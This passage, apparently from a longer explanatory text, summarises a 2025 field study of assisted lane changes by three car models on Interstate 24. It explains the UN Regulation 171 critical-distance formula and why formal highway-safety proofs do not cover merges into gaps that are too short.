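*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) measured how cars already on sale change lanes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University drove six instrumented cars in normal traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville for a week in autumn 2024. Five of the cars could change lanes by themselves while a driver supervised. The researchers recorded 692 manual and assisted lane changes. In 161 of them, another instrumented car was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. These were enough to judge the safety margins of three models, which the study labels A, B and C. In some tests, drivers deliberately kept the second car close, so the results don't show how often short gaps occur in everyday driving.

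As a yardstick, Mattas and colleagues used the critical distance from UN Regulation 171, which doesn't apply in the United States. For a car merging at speed v ahead of one at speed v_rear, it is

1.4·(v_rear − v) + (v_rear − v)²/(2·3) + 1·v.

The driver behind gets 1.4 seconds to react, then brakes at 3 m/s² to match the merging car's speed, and must still have a gap of one second. If the merging car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the car behind at 30, the initial gap must be 36.2 metres. For the same speeds, the highway proof of Loos and colleagues requires 50.9 metres with the earlier braking values, because it allows the merging car to brake hard at any time.

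Both the human drivers and the assistance systems made some lane changes at less than the critical distance. Model C kept the critical distance more often than models A and B. One assisted lane change by model A was so tight that the driver behind had to brake at more than 3 m/s², and the people in the cars considered it unsafe. The researchers didn't try to repeat it, but they assume it also happens to customers because the system behaves very consistently.

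A lane change took about 5 seconds in the fastest model and 7 or more in the others. In 7 seconds, a car travelling 5 metres per second faster gains 35 metres, which would use up almost all of the 36.2 metres if its driver didn't react. A guard checked only at the start, as in the 2015 model, can therefore become false before these cars finish changing lanes.

All three models also made lane changes that forced the driver behind to slow down, if only mildly. In dense traffic, such braking often grows stronger as it passes from car to car. The proofs of Loos and colleagues and of Hilscher and colleagues exclude these manoeuvres, since a car in their models may enter only a gap that is already large enough. Their theorems therefore don't apply to a road on which cars merge like this, so the measurements don't contradict them.
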